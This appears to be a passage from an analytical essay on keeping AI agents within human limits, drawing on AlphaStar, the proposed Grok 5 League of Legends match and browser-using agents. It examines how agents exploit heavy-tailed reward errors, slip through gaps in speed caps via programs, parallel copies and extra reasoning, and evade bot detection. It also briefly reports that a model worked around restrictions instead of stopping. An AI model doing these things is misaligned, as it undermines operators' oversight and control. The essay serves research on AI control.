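| 1% chance of 1,000 points | 0.15 nats | About 10 nats |
| 0.001% chance of 1,000,000 points | 0.0003 nats | About 10 nats |

If errors in the reward have a heavy tail, the agent can make its KL divergence from the reference policy as small as it likes by seeking a rarer and larger error. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence, while doing no better at the real task than the reference policy. Their proof for sequences of actions assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the final state. These assumptions fit a language model writing an answer better than a StarCraft match. The proof also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

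The opposite result needs stronger conditions. If the errors and the true value of an outcome are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough can raise the true value to any level. Kwa and colleagues think the errors and the true value are not independent in practice. They found two language reward models consistent with light tails, though they could not search every possible text.

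Kwa and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Laidlaw and others to compare the situations an agent reaches, instead of its individual actions, with those in human play. This could help when each action looks human but the whole sequence does not, because a game played entirely in bursts passes through situations that people rarely reach. Kwa and colleagues reply that a KL penalty on situations has the same weakness when rewards are heavy-tailed.

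A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. AlphaStar's reward for a match was −1, 0 or +1, so exploiting a glitch could not earn more than a win. An agent trained on raw game scores lacks this protection. Bounding the reward doesn't solve the problem Cohen and colleagues identified, because their theorem already assumes a reward between 0 and 1.

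## Testing whether the limits hold

Outsiders judging whether an agent plays within human limits may have only its designers' description of the caps, delays and penalties. Even an accurate description is not enough, because the December 2018 version of AlphaStar could fight in superhuman bursts without breaking its caps. Outsiders have to test how the agent plays, starting with a record of its games.

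### Logging every action and finding the fastest window

The record needs every command and the time it entered the game. StarCraft II's replay files contain both, and the game can run the commands again to reproduce the match. If the rerun produces a different game, some logged commands are missing or have the wrong time. Analysis tools can also lose information. For example, the one Korzekwa used left out camera movements, so it could not have detected an agent that moved its view rapidly around the map.

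The log should include any commands that the limiter rejected. If an agent keeps sending forty commands a second and the limiter drops most of them, the agent is staying within the limit only because of the limiter. Even a complete log may not show the agent's full speed, because an agent that won easily in the logged games may not have needed it.

The tester then slides a window of length L along the log and finds

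N(L) = the most actions in any period of L seconds

for several lengths, such as 0.25, 1, 5, 15 and 60 seconds. Korzekwa instead divided each game into consecutive five-second bins, which can hide a burst. If an agent takes 40 actions in two seconds and a boundary falls in the middle, each bin contains 20 actions and shows 240 APM. A sliding window catches all 40 and shows 480.

For example, the agent fails if it ever issues ten separate orders in a quarter of a second and no professional issues more than three. The agent and the professionals need the same amount of recorded play, because adding games can raise a maximum but never lower it. For the Battle.net games, Vinyals and colleagues give AlphaStar's highest rates as 755 actions per minute with Terran, 621 with Protoss and 1,192 with Zerg. The human maxima for the same races were 890, 1,814 and 4,199. AlphaStar passes with every race,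 but the test is lenient because holding down keys probably inflated the human figures.

Separate figures for one-second windows would be more useful. According to Korzekwa, DeepMind said in 2019 that it had limited the agent's actions per second as well as per minute, but the published paper specifies only a cap of 22 actions in five seconds.

An agent that passes the test has not exceeded human speed in the recorded games. It may still play at a professional's top speed in every fight, or achieve much more with each action than a human does.

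### Comparing whole distributions

To catch an agent that is always at its best, the tester has to compare how often each speed occurs. Let F(x) be the share of five-second periods in which a player acts at x APM or slower. A common measure of the difference between two players is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their curves:

D = max |F_agent(x) − F_human(x)| over all speeds x

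If people exceed 300 APM in 10 per cent of their fighting periods and the agent does so in 60 per cent, D is at least 0.5, even if their peaks are identical.

The periods compared must come from similar situations. Suppose a person and an agent both act at 400 APM for a tenth of the game and at 150 APM for the rest. Their distributions over the whole game are the same, but the person's fast periods may come early in the game, while switching back and forth between the workers and the main building, as MaNa did, and the agent's may come in battle. Korzekwa separated combat from other play by eye. Software could do this more consistently by counting a period as combat whenever both sides' units lose health.

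Some difference is normal because people differ from one another. The tester can calculate D for each professional against all the others and fail the agent if its D is larger than nearly all of theirs.

A program trained to tell players apart can find differences that the tester didn't think to measure. OECD's *AI System Targets Cheating in Honor of Kings, Bans 1.27 Million Accounts* (2026) describes one that looks for account boosting, where someone else plays on a person's account to raise its rank. It uses habits such as how a player moves and times attack combinations. The method would suit a test of agents because it needs only logs of play, though the number of bans doesn't show how often the program was right. Any difference it finds may be harmless, so the tester still has to work out whether it helps the agent win.

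Matching distributions are evidence only about what the log contains, which doesn't include how much the agent took in from each view of the screen.

### Tightening one limit at a time

The next test is to make one limit stricter, retrain the agent and see how often it still wins. Retraining is essential because otherwise the agent may do badly just from lack of practice under the new limit, as in Gran Turismo.

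If an agent's success rate drops sharply when its action cap is lowered slightly, the agent depended on acting near its limit. This alone doesn't show that the original limit was superhuman, because a professional would also play worse with fewer actions. Korzekwa suggests comparing the cap with the lowest speed at which a person can still succeed at the highest level. A cap at that speed is not unreasonably strict, since people can win with it, and an agent that needs a higher cap to win is relying on speed that a person can do without.

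An agent can also pass this test because one advantage makes up for the loss of another. The figures below are invented.

| Advantages the agent keeps | Games won |
|---|---|
| Speed and precision | 80% |
| Precision only | 78% |
| Speed only | 79% |
| Neither | 40% |

Suppose an agent has two advantages over humans, and removing either one hardly matters but removing both halves its success. A tester who tightens one limit at a time would miss this and conclude that the agent wins through strategy. Halving AlphaStar's action cap barely reduced its performance, but it could still select any set of units. The tester should therefore tighten limits in pairs as well as individually. With six limits there are 15 pairs, each of which requires another training run.

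### Training agents to look for gaps

An agent may stay within human limits only because it has not yet found a way around them. The tester can check by training new agents to look for one.

Nine of the twelve agents training in AlphaStar's league had a similar role. These "exploiters" searched for weaknesses in the three main agents or in the league as a whole. A main exploiter trained against the main agents until it beat all three in more than 70 per cent of games or reached a time limit. It then restarted as a copy of the imitation policy, which encouraged it to find a different weakness. In a simplified test, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, so the exploiters probably exposed real weaknesses.

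Those exploiters looked for ways to beat other agents under the same limits. A tester looking for gaps in the limits should remove the penalty for departing from human play, because it may discourage agents from inhuman play that the interface allows. Some agents can train only to win, while others can be rewarded directly for an inhuman feat, such as giving separate orders to as many units as possible within one second. The second group may find a gap sooner because they don't have to learn the rest of the game.

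The limits fail if any of these agents obeys every rule but still does something no person could. For example, it might send orders to spots one pixel apart because the limiter counts them as duplicates. The tester can check the logs to see whether the agent under test has ever used the gap. Even if it hasn't, further training could lead it to do so. If no agent finds a gap, a longer search or a better learning algorithm might still find one.

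### Asking people which player is the machine

In a blind test, the tester mixes the agent's games with games by people of similar strength and asks judges to pick out the agent's. The judges can be opponents, spectators or analysts with the full replay, and each group sees different evidence.

Small tests can easily miss a difference between an agent and a human. In 100 independent choices between one human and one agent, a judge who guesses has about a 4 per cent chance of getting 59 or more right, so 59 is a reasonable threshold for failing the agent. But a judge who can recognise the agent 55 per cent of the time will score below 59 about three times in four.

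The judges' reasons matter as much as their score. An agent that judges recognise by its impossibly fast fighting has a different problem from one they recognise by its foolish mistakes. Even if no judge recognises the agent, it may have advantages that they couldn't see or didn't look for.

### AlphaStar's games on the public ladder

In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on Battle.net's European ladder, a ranked competition that matches players of similar skill. It played only people who had opted in, which most players had. Its opponents therefore knew they might face it, but not when. An anonymous account name did little to identify it, since people often use them too.

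Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar at three stages of training. At the middle stage, it lost its anonymity after 50 games, so they stopped the games while its rating was still rising. For the final stage, they spread the games over several accounts, partly to make AlphaStar harder to identify.

The secrecy was meant to give a fair estimate of playing strength. People who don't know which opponent is the machine can't prepare for it, so Vinyals and colleagues caution that the games don't directly measure how easily players could exploit AlphaStar if they met it repeatedly. They also don't report asking opponents to guess whether they had faced a machine, so there is no rate of correct guesses to compare with chance.

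The AlphaStar paper includes a statement from TLO, who advised the project. He called the agent very fair and wrote that its control was not at a level "that a human couldn't theoretically achieve". This is a low standard, because an agent could meet it while performing every time a manoeuvre that a person might manage once in a hundred attempts. TLO also knew that he was judging AlphaStar, so his statement is an expert review rather than the result of a blind test.

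Other players recognised the agent mainly from replays. Korzekwa describes a game won by Lowko, a Dutch streamer who ranked in roughly the top 2 per cent of players. Near the end, Lowko noticed his opponent acting strangely in a lost position. It lifted its buildings off the ground, which Terran players can do to move them out of reach, and flew workers into his base to attack his units. A person could have done this too, but the replay showed odd control throughout the game. Most notably, the opponent never used the control-group hotkeys, and Korzekwa knows of no high-level player who does without them.

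Players later shared dozens of replays of suspected AlphaStar games, which showed the same omission. Korzekwa considers it unclear whether anyone could tell during a match that they were playing AlphaStar. The replays can't show how recognisable the agent was, because nobody counted the opponents who suspected nothing or the human players mistaken for it.

An agent can also pass unnoticed during a game without having human limits. Opponents see the agent's units but not its camera or its data, so they couldn't tell that AlphaStar knew exactly when each weapon would be ready to fire. Korzekwa expected DeepMind to choose realistic speed limits for the ladder, because superhuman speed would have revealed the agent and spoiled the experiment. That incentive applied only to advantages that opponents would notice.

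The behavior that reveals a player to be an AI may have little to do with its advantage. AlphaStar plays without control groups, which doesn't in itself help a player. If a designer made it press the control-group keys before every order, it would look more human in replays but could still select units as freely as before.

### The Grok 5 proposal

Musk's proposed match between Grok 5 and a top League of Legends team shows that a short set of rules can leave a lot untested. In League of Legends, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a champion. According to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*, Musk did not name an opponent, but the reigning world champions, T1, replied that they were ready. Marc Merrill, co-founder of the game's developer, Riot Games, answered "let's discuss".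 Most of the people whose opinions Sheep Esports (2025) collected considered T1 heavy favourites under the proposed conditions.

The match does not appear to have taken place by November 2026, so the only rules to test are the two in Musk's post. In April, International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported that nobody had confirmed a date.

| Aspect of play | What the rules fix | What they leave open |
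|---|---|---|
| Vision | A camera on the monitor, with no better than 20/20 vision | Whether the whole screen may be sharp at once |
| Reaction | No faster than human | Which humans, and for what kind of response |
| Click rate | No faster than human | Which humans, the averaging window, and whether key presses count |
| Aim | Nothing | Whether every click may land on the exact pixel |
| Teamwork | Nothing | Whether five champions may share one model and everything it sees |
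| Training | Nothing | How much practice and what data Grok may have |

The reaction rule may not prevent the complaint it seems meant to address. Sheep Esports reported that after OpenAI Five beat his Dota 2 team in 2019, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said he was uncomfortable that the machine could "out-reflex you over and over". OpenAI Five's reaction time was only about the same as a person's simple reaction time. Grok could meet the same standard and still dodge attacks faster than a player who has to decide which way to move.

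The click rule doesn't set a period over which clicks are averaged, so it could permit bursts like AlphaStar's. Read literally, it also doesn't limit key presses, which players use for most of their champions' abilities.

Coordination could be the largest gap. miscellaneousstuff assumes that Grok would control all five champions. If one model receives all five views, whatever one champion sees is immediately available to the other four. Suppose a T1 player takes one second to warn a teammate of an ambush, and the teammate takes another half second to respond. With the same reaction time, Grok's second champion could respond in half a second total. Five separate copies of the model that could communicate only by speech would have to coordinate more like a human team.

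Press reports also mention conditions beyond the two rules. Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, cites another outlet for a ban on access to the game's code or data feeds. Musk wrote that Grok 5 is designed to learn any game "just by reading the instructions and experimenting", but this describes the model and doesn't restrict how xAI trains it. According to Outlook Respawn's *Musk Pulled Engineers Off Projects to Fix Grok's Gaming Knowledge*, relaying a Business Insider investigation, by the end of 2025 xAI had a team dedicated to training Grok for the game, with the goal of reaching Challenger, the highest rank. Such training would not break either rule, but it would make a win weaker evidence that Grok can learn any game by itself.

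For a proper test, Riot would first record the commands of all ten players in the same format. The tester could then compare each of Grok's champions with the T1 player in the same role, over windows from a quarter of a second to a minute. Aim and the time taken to dodge an attack would have to be compared separately, because a click count doesn't measure them. xAI could measure the value of shared vision by playing one series with a single model and another with five separate copies. Both series would need far more games than an exhibition provides, since a team only as good as T1 would win three games in a row one time in eight.

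T1 would know which side was the AI, so any blind test would have to come earlier, in anonymous games on the public server. International Business Times mentions rumours that some Korean accounts with very high win rates belonged to an AI, but xAI had not confirmed them. A high win rate is poor evidence of whether an account belongs to an AI, because an exceptional human player on a new account would have one too.

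## Whether speed caps can hold a general-purpose agent within human limits

StarCraft limits how much a single order can do, so a cap on orders also roughly limits what an agent gets done. Agents that use computers have no such limit on a single action. They are usually language models that read a screenshot or the text of a web page and reply with a click, a typed command or a whole program. A cap of 60 actions a minute could therefore allow 60 clicks or 60 programs, so it may keep an agent's visible actions at a human pace while the agent achieves far more than a person could.

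### How browsing agents type and point

Today's browsing agents type much faster than people. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded every key press, scroll and mouse movement. Seven agents and 56 university students used it to book a flight, shop for keyboards and reply to a forum thread. Four of the agents typed at least some text key by key. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the gap between keystrokes runs from the release of one key to the press of the next.

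| | Gap between keys | Time each key stays down | Characters a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 120 ms | 97 ms | 275 |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 53 ms | 1,100 |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11 ms | 2,900 |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10 ms | 3,900 |
| Claude | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms | 40,000 |

Even these speeds understate the difference, because Skyvern typed only the last 20 characters of a long text and entered the rest all at once, and the three agents missing from the table pasted their text. Claude also normally filled in a whole field in one step. It typed only in the forum task, where the instructions told agents to type their reply instead of pasting it. Those instructions did not mention speed, and Claude left less than a millisecond between keys.

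The students moved the mouse in continuous paths, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target. Agents don't always behave this way. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded more than 150 pixels of mouse movement by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in one scenario, and describes Skyvern's behaviour as human-like. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), people generally moved the pointer and scrolled more per website visit than agents did.

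Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, expected agents to have a distinctive rhythm, with bursts of actions less than a second apart and longer pauses while the model runs. But the agents were identifiable because the software operating the browser did not produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse sends. The detector still recognised agents that replayed recorded human mouse paths. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, whereas the agents did other tasks, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the measured differences.

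A designer could easily remove the timing differences. *Proof-of-Agentness* considers timing patterns unreliable as evidence for this reason, and *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that newer models already vary their mouse movements slightly. Typing at 275 characters a minute would make an agent look more human but would hardly slow down one that does most of its work through programs.

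### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a machine could surpass people. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, and it doesn't have to be faster than they are.

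Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence was about machines far beyond human ability, but it also applies to smaller advantages. A cap on actions limits only how fast an agent can take the actions being counted. It does not limit the number of agents or the quality of their decisions.

Bostrom adds that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. If he is right, an agent that acts slowly but reasons well might write faster software or organise a large group of other agents. A cap on the speed of its own actions would then delay its speed advantage but not prevent it.

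### Programs that count as one action

*Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) describes an interface where one action can be a Python program of up to 20,000 characters, with loops and any number of mouse and keyboard operations. At the students' typing speed, a person would need about 73 minutes just to type a program that long, but it would count as one action under a cap on actions.

Suppose an agent has to rename 5,000 files under a cap of 60 actions a minute. If each file takes six clicks and key presses, renaming them all by hand takes 30,000 actions, or 500 minutes. If the agent instead spends one second submitting a program that renames 100 files a second, it finishes in 51 seconds. That is equivalent to about 35,000 manual actions a minute, nearly 600 times the cap.

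Counting every typed character as an action reduces the gap but doesn't close it. A 300-character program would take five minutes to enter, so the whole job would take just under six minutes, still about 86 times faster than doing it by hand.

Using programs is within human limits, since a human programmer would also write one to rename 5,000 files. The agent's advantage is that it can write a program in seconds, even for small jobs that a person would do faster by clicking. A fair comparison therefore needs people who can use the same tools as the agent.

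Measured savings have been much smaller than in the example. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same model on similar data and tested them on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. The version limited to mouse and keyboard averaged 22.1 steps per task and succeeded in 50.4 per cent of tasks. The version that could also use shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) averaged 14.0 steps and succeeded in 53.6 per cent. In *CoAct-1*, Song, Dai and colleagues (2025) let an agent run whole scripts and report 10.15 steps per task, against 15 for leading agents that only click. That comparison is weaker because the agents also used different models.

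These results suggest that programs do about one and a half times as much per step as clicks. But Chen and colleagues stopped every attempt after 50 steps, and a benchmark of short tasks can't show savings of thousands of steps. The advantage of programs should be much larger in repetitive work with many files or records.

Access to programs also helps an agent only if it can use them well. Before training, access to shell commands lowered the success rate of Chen and colleagues' model from 38.8 to 18.4 per cent. Part of the training then rewarded the agent for using commands on tasks where they gave a clear advantage. A test before that training can therefore be misleading, as with AlphaStar's action cap.

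### Thinking between permitted actions

A cap on actions does not limit how much the agent can compute between them. Suppose an agent may act once every ten seconds and its model writes 100 words of reasoning a second. It can write 1,000 words before each action, while a person thinking at five words a second gets through 50. If the operator runs 20 copies of the model at once and keeps the best plan, the total rises to 20,000 words.

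Tightening the cap makes this difference larger. Halving the agent's rate to one action every 20 seconds doubles the time it has to consider each action, so the single model has time for 2,000 words instead of 1,000. AlphaStar could not benefit from the extra time because its network did only one calculation for each action.

An agent can also use the time to rehearse. It might copy a set of files to a private folder, try several programs on the copies and then run the best one on the originals. If the cap applies only to actions on the originals, the agent has used one action, however many programs it tried.

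*Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's point that computer components can run ten million times faster than neurons. That ratio doesn't show how fast an artificial mind would think, since it may need many more steps to reach a decision. Today's agents often think for so long between actions that a speed cap wouldn't affect them. For example, an agent that takes eight seconds to choose each action never reaches a limit of one action per second. In Wang and colleagues' study, the agents typically finished a task within three minutes, but Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight, even though it typed fast.

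Extra thinking also has limits. An agent can use it to improve a plan for reorganising files, because the files are in front of it, but it can't work out how a stranger will answer an email and still has to wait for the reply.

### Copies that each obey the cap

A thousand copies of an agent, each limited to 60 actions a minute, can together take 60,000 actions a minute without any copy exceeding its cap. Someone reading the log of any one copy would see nothing unusual.

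How much the copies help depends on the task. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n copies can divide the rest equally, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

A thousand copies of an agent can finish a task 1,000 times faster if they can divide it completely, but only about five times faster if a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence. Sending messages to strangers is close to the first case, while negotiating a contract is much closer to the second because each offer depends on the last reply.

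*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one person would. Groups also lose time communicating.

Copies of software can avoid some of that problem. According to Bostrom, digital minds could be duplicated with their goals intact, and some kinds could share memories. OpenAI Five's copies had a simple version of this advantage because their observations were nearly identical. But human groups benefit from members who know different things, and a thousand identical copies may all make the same mistake.

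An operator with enough computing power can start a thousand copies of an agent within minutes, each working at human speed. A large company also consists of people who each work at human speed, and nobody would call its output inhuman, but it needs months or years to hire a thousand people. A designer therefore has to decide whether the human limit refers to one person, a team or an organisation, and apply the cap to all the copies together.

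### Better choices at the same speed

Some advantages do not depend on speed or numbers. Holding a quality superintelligence to exactly human speed would leave its greater intelligence untouched.

Suppose a project needs 20 correct decisions in a row, and a person and an agent both make one decision a minute. The person is right 90 per cent of the time and the agent 99 per cent. The person completes the project with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and the agent with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Slowing the agent to one decision an hour would delay the project but not change its chance of success.

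The example exaggerates the advantage because people can often notice and correct a mistake. Still, the agent would keep some advantage at any speed, much as AlphaStar's precise control helped it even when it acted no faster than a professional.

### What a cap achieves

A cap is useful when harm grows with the number of actions. If n copies each do r harmful things a minute and people need T minutes to notice and stop them, the total harm is

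harm = n · r · T

Suppose an agent misunderstands an instruction and starts deleting customer records, and someone notices after 15 minutes. At 2,000 deletions a minute, the company loses 30,000 records. A cap of ten deletions a minute reduces the loss to 150. Even if 20 capped copies make the same mistake, they delete 3,000 records, a tenth of the loss from one uncapped agent.

The benefit of a speed cap depends on somebody watching the agent. If the single capped agent runs unnoticed for a 48-hour weekend, it deletes 28,800 records, almost as many as the uncapped agent deleted in 15 minutes. A cap also offers little protection when one action does all the damage, such as a large payment to the wrong account.

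Slowing an agent down makes it easier for people to approve its actions before they happen. If a reviewer can check four actions a minute, an agent that acts 60 times a minute needs 15 reviewers. If the agent is limited to four actions a minute, one reviewer can keep up, unless an action takes more than 15 seconds to understand, as a 20,000-character program would.

Caps also make strategies that depend on volume less effective. Suppose one stranger in 10,000 answers an unwanted sales message. An agent that sends 100,000 messages a day gets an average of ten answers a day, but an agent limited to 100 messages a day gets one answer every 100 days. A hundred copies with separate accounts would together get one answer a day, so the cap has to apply to their combined messages. The cap may also cause displacement, as penalties can, because an agent that can send only a few messages gains more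 from making each one persuasive.

### Rate limits on websites

A website can limit how often visitors send requests, whatever software they use. Wang and colleagues note that web firewalls can slow or block traffic they classify as coming from AI bots. Choudhary and colleagues describe a system from the internet company Cloudflare that lets agents identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, so sites can set a separate rate limit for them. But agents don't have to sign their requests.

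Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and sent all seven agents to their website. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identified itself, and the other six completed their tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test rate limits, but one that relied on the same identification would presumably have missed the same six agents.

Behaviour can help to identify agents that don't declare themselves. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on typing, scrolling and mouse movements, and it recognised nearly every visitor correctly, scoring 0.999 out of a possible 1. On a task missing from its training data, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but adding information about each visitor's browser kept it at 0.93 or above. They expect detection to become harder as agents imitate people more closely.

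Applying the same rate limit to every visitor avoids the need to tell agents from people. It holds each account to a human pace, but a thousand slow agents on separate accounts can look like ordinary customers. Wang and colleagues mention that keeping traffic low already helps bots evade basic detection. None of these studies measured how agents change their behaviour under a rate limit, so there is little evidence of how well such limits work against agents trying to finish a task.

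### What to count instead of clicks

Designers can close some of the gaps in speed caps by counting something closer to what the agent achieves. They can count operations, which are changes such as renaming a file, sending a message or writing a record.

| What the cap counts | Large programs | Thinking between actions | Many copies | Better choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and commands | Not limited | Not limited | Not limited | Not limited |
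| Operations | Limited | Not limited | Limited if copies share a budget | Not limited |
| Requests to a service | Limited on that service | Not limited | Limited if accounts share a budget | Not limited |
| Computation | Partly limited | Limited | Limited if copies share a budget | Partly limited |
| Total effect across copies | Limited | Not limited | Limited | Partly limited |

Counting operations is the closest equivalent to counting a game agent's commands after the software has expanded any repeats. No software can tell from the code alone how many operations every possible program will perform, so a limiter has to count while the program runs and stop it when the budget is used up. This can leave a job unfinished, with 500 files renamed and 4,500 unchanged, unless the agent can see its remaining budget.

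A service can easily count requests, because they all pass through its own computers. But one request may change a thousand records, so the service also has to limit the size of each request. It can't detect work that the agent does elsewhere.

A limit on computation restricts how much an agent can think between actions. The operator could cap the words a model generates or the processor time it uses. A better model may achieve more with the same amount of computation, so the operator would have to revise the limit for each new model. A tight limit could also make the agent less safe if the agent responds by checking its work less.

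Total effect is the most direct measure and the hardest to define. An operator might allow a group of agents to spend £1,000, contact 200 people and change 5,000 records in a day. By choosing well, the agents could still get more for £1,000 than a person could, but they couldn't spend more. The software needs one shared record of what every copy has done. If 1,000 copies share a budget of 60 operations a minute, each gets one operation about every 17 minutes on average, so adding copies no longer increases the total. An operator can enforce a shared budget for its own agents, but a website may not know which accounts belong to the same operator.

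A speed limit inside the agent's software can allow faster bursts where the actions take effect. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys, but Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 5.3 milliseconds on their website, probably because the browser held back some key presses and then processed them in quick succession. Counting the actions there, instead of in the agent's software, avoids this problem.

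### Limiting what an agent can do and influencing what it wants

None of these counts fully deals with the agent's better choices, and all of them leave its goals unchanged. Bostrom makes a related distinction between capability control and motivation selection as ways of controlling an advanced AI. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes the first as restricting what the AI can do. The forum's *Motivation selection method* describes the second as influencing what the AI wants to do.

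In Bostrom's terms, a speed cap is a form of capability control. A reward penalty during training is closer to motivation selection, because it changes which actions the agent tends to choose. But a penalty that the agent faces while in use would be an incentive, which Bostrom counts as capability control.

*Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, argues that several forms of capability control only stall a superintelligence. They can help temporarily while people look for better solutions, but another AI without the same restrictions may overtake the controlled one. It adds that this view might be too pessimistic. A similar problem could arise with ordinary agents, because a company whose agents work ten times slower than a competitor's has a strong reason to raise the cap.

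Even with a cap in force, an agent motivated to finish its task has a reason to look for whatever the cap doesn't count. In most of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), its model Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases didn't test speed caps, so they don't show how often an agent would try to avoid one. They are still a good reason to enforce a cap in software that the agent can't change, and to train the agent to stop and ask when it reaches the limit.
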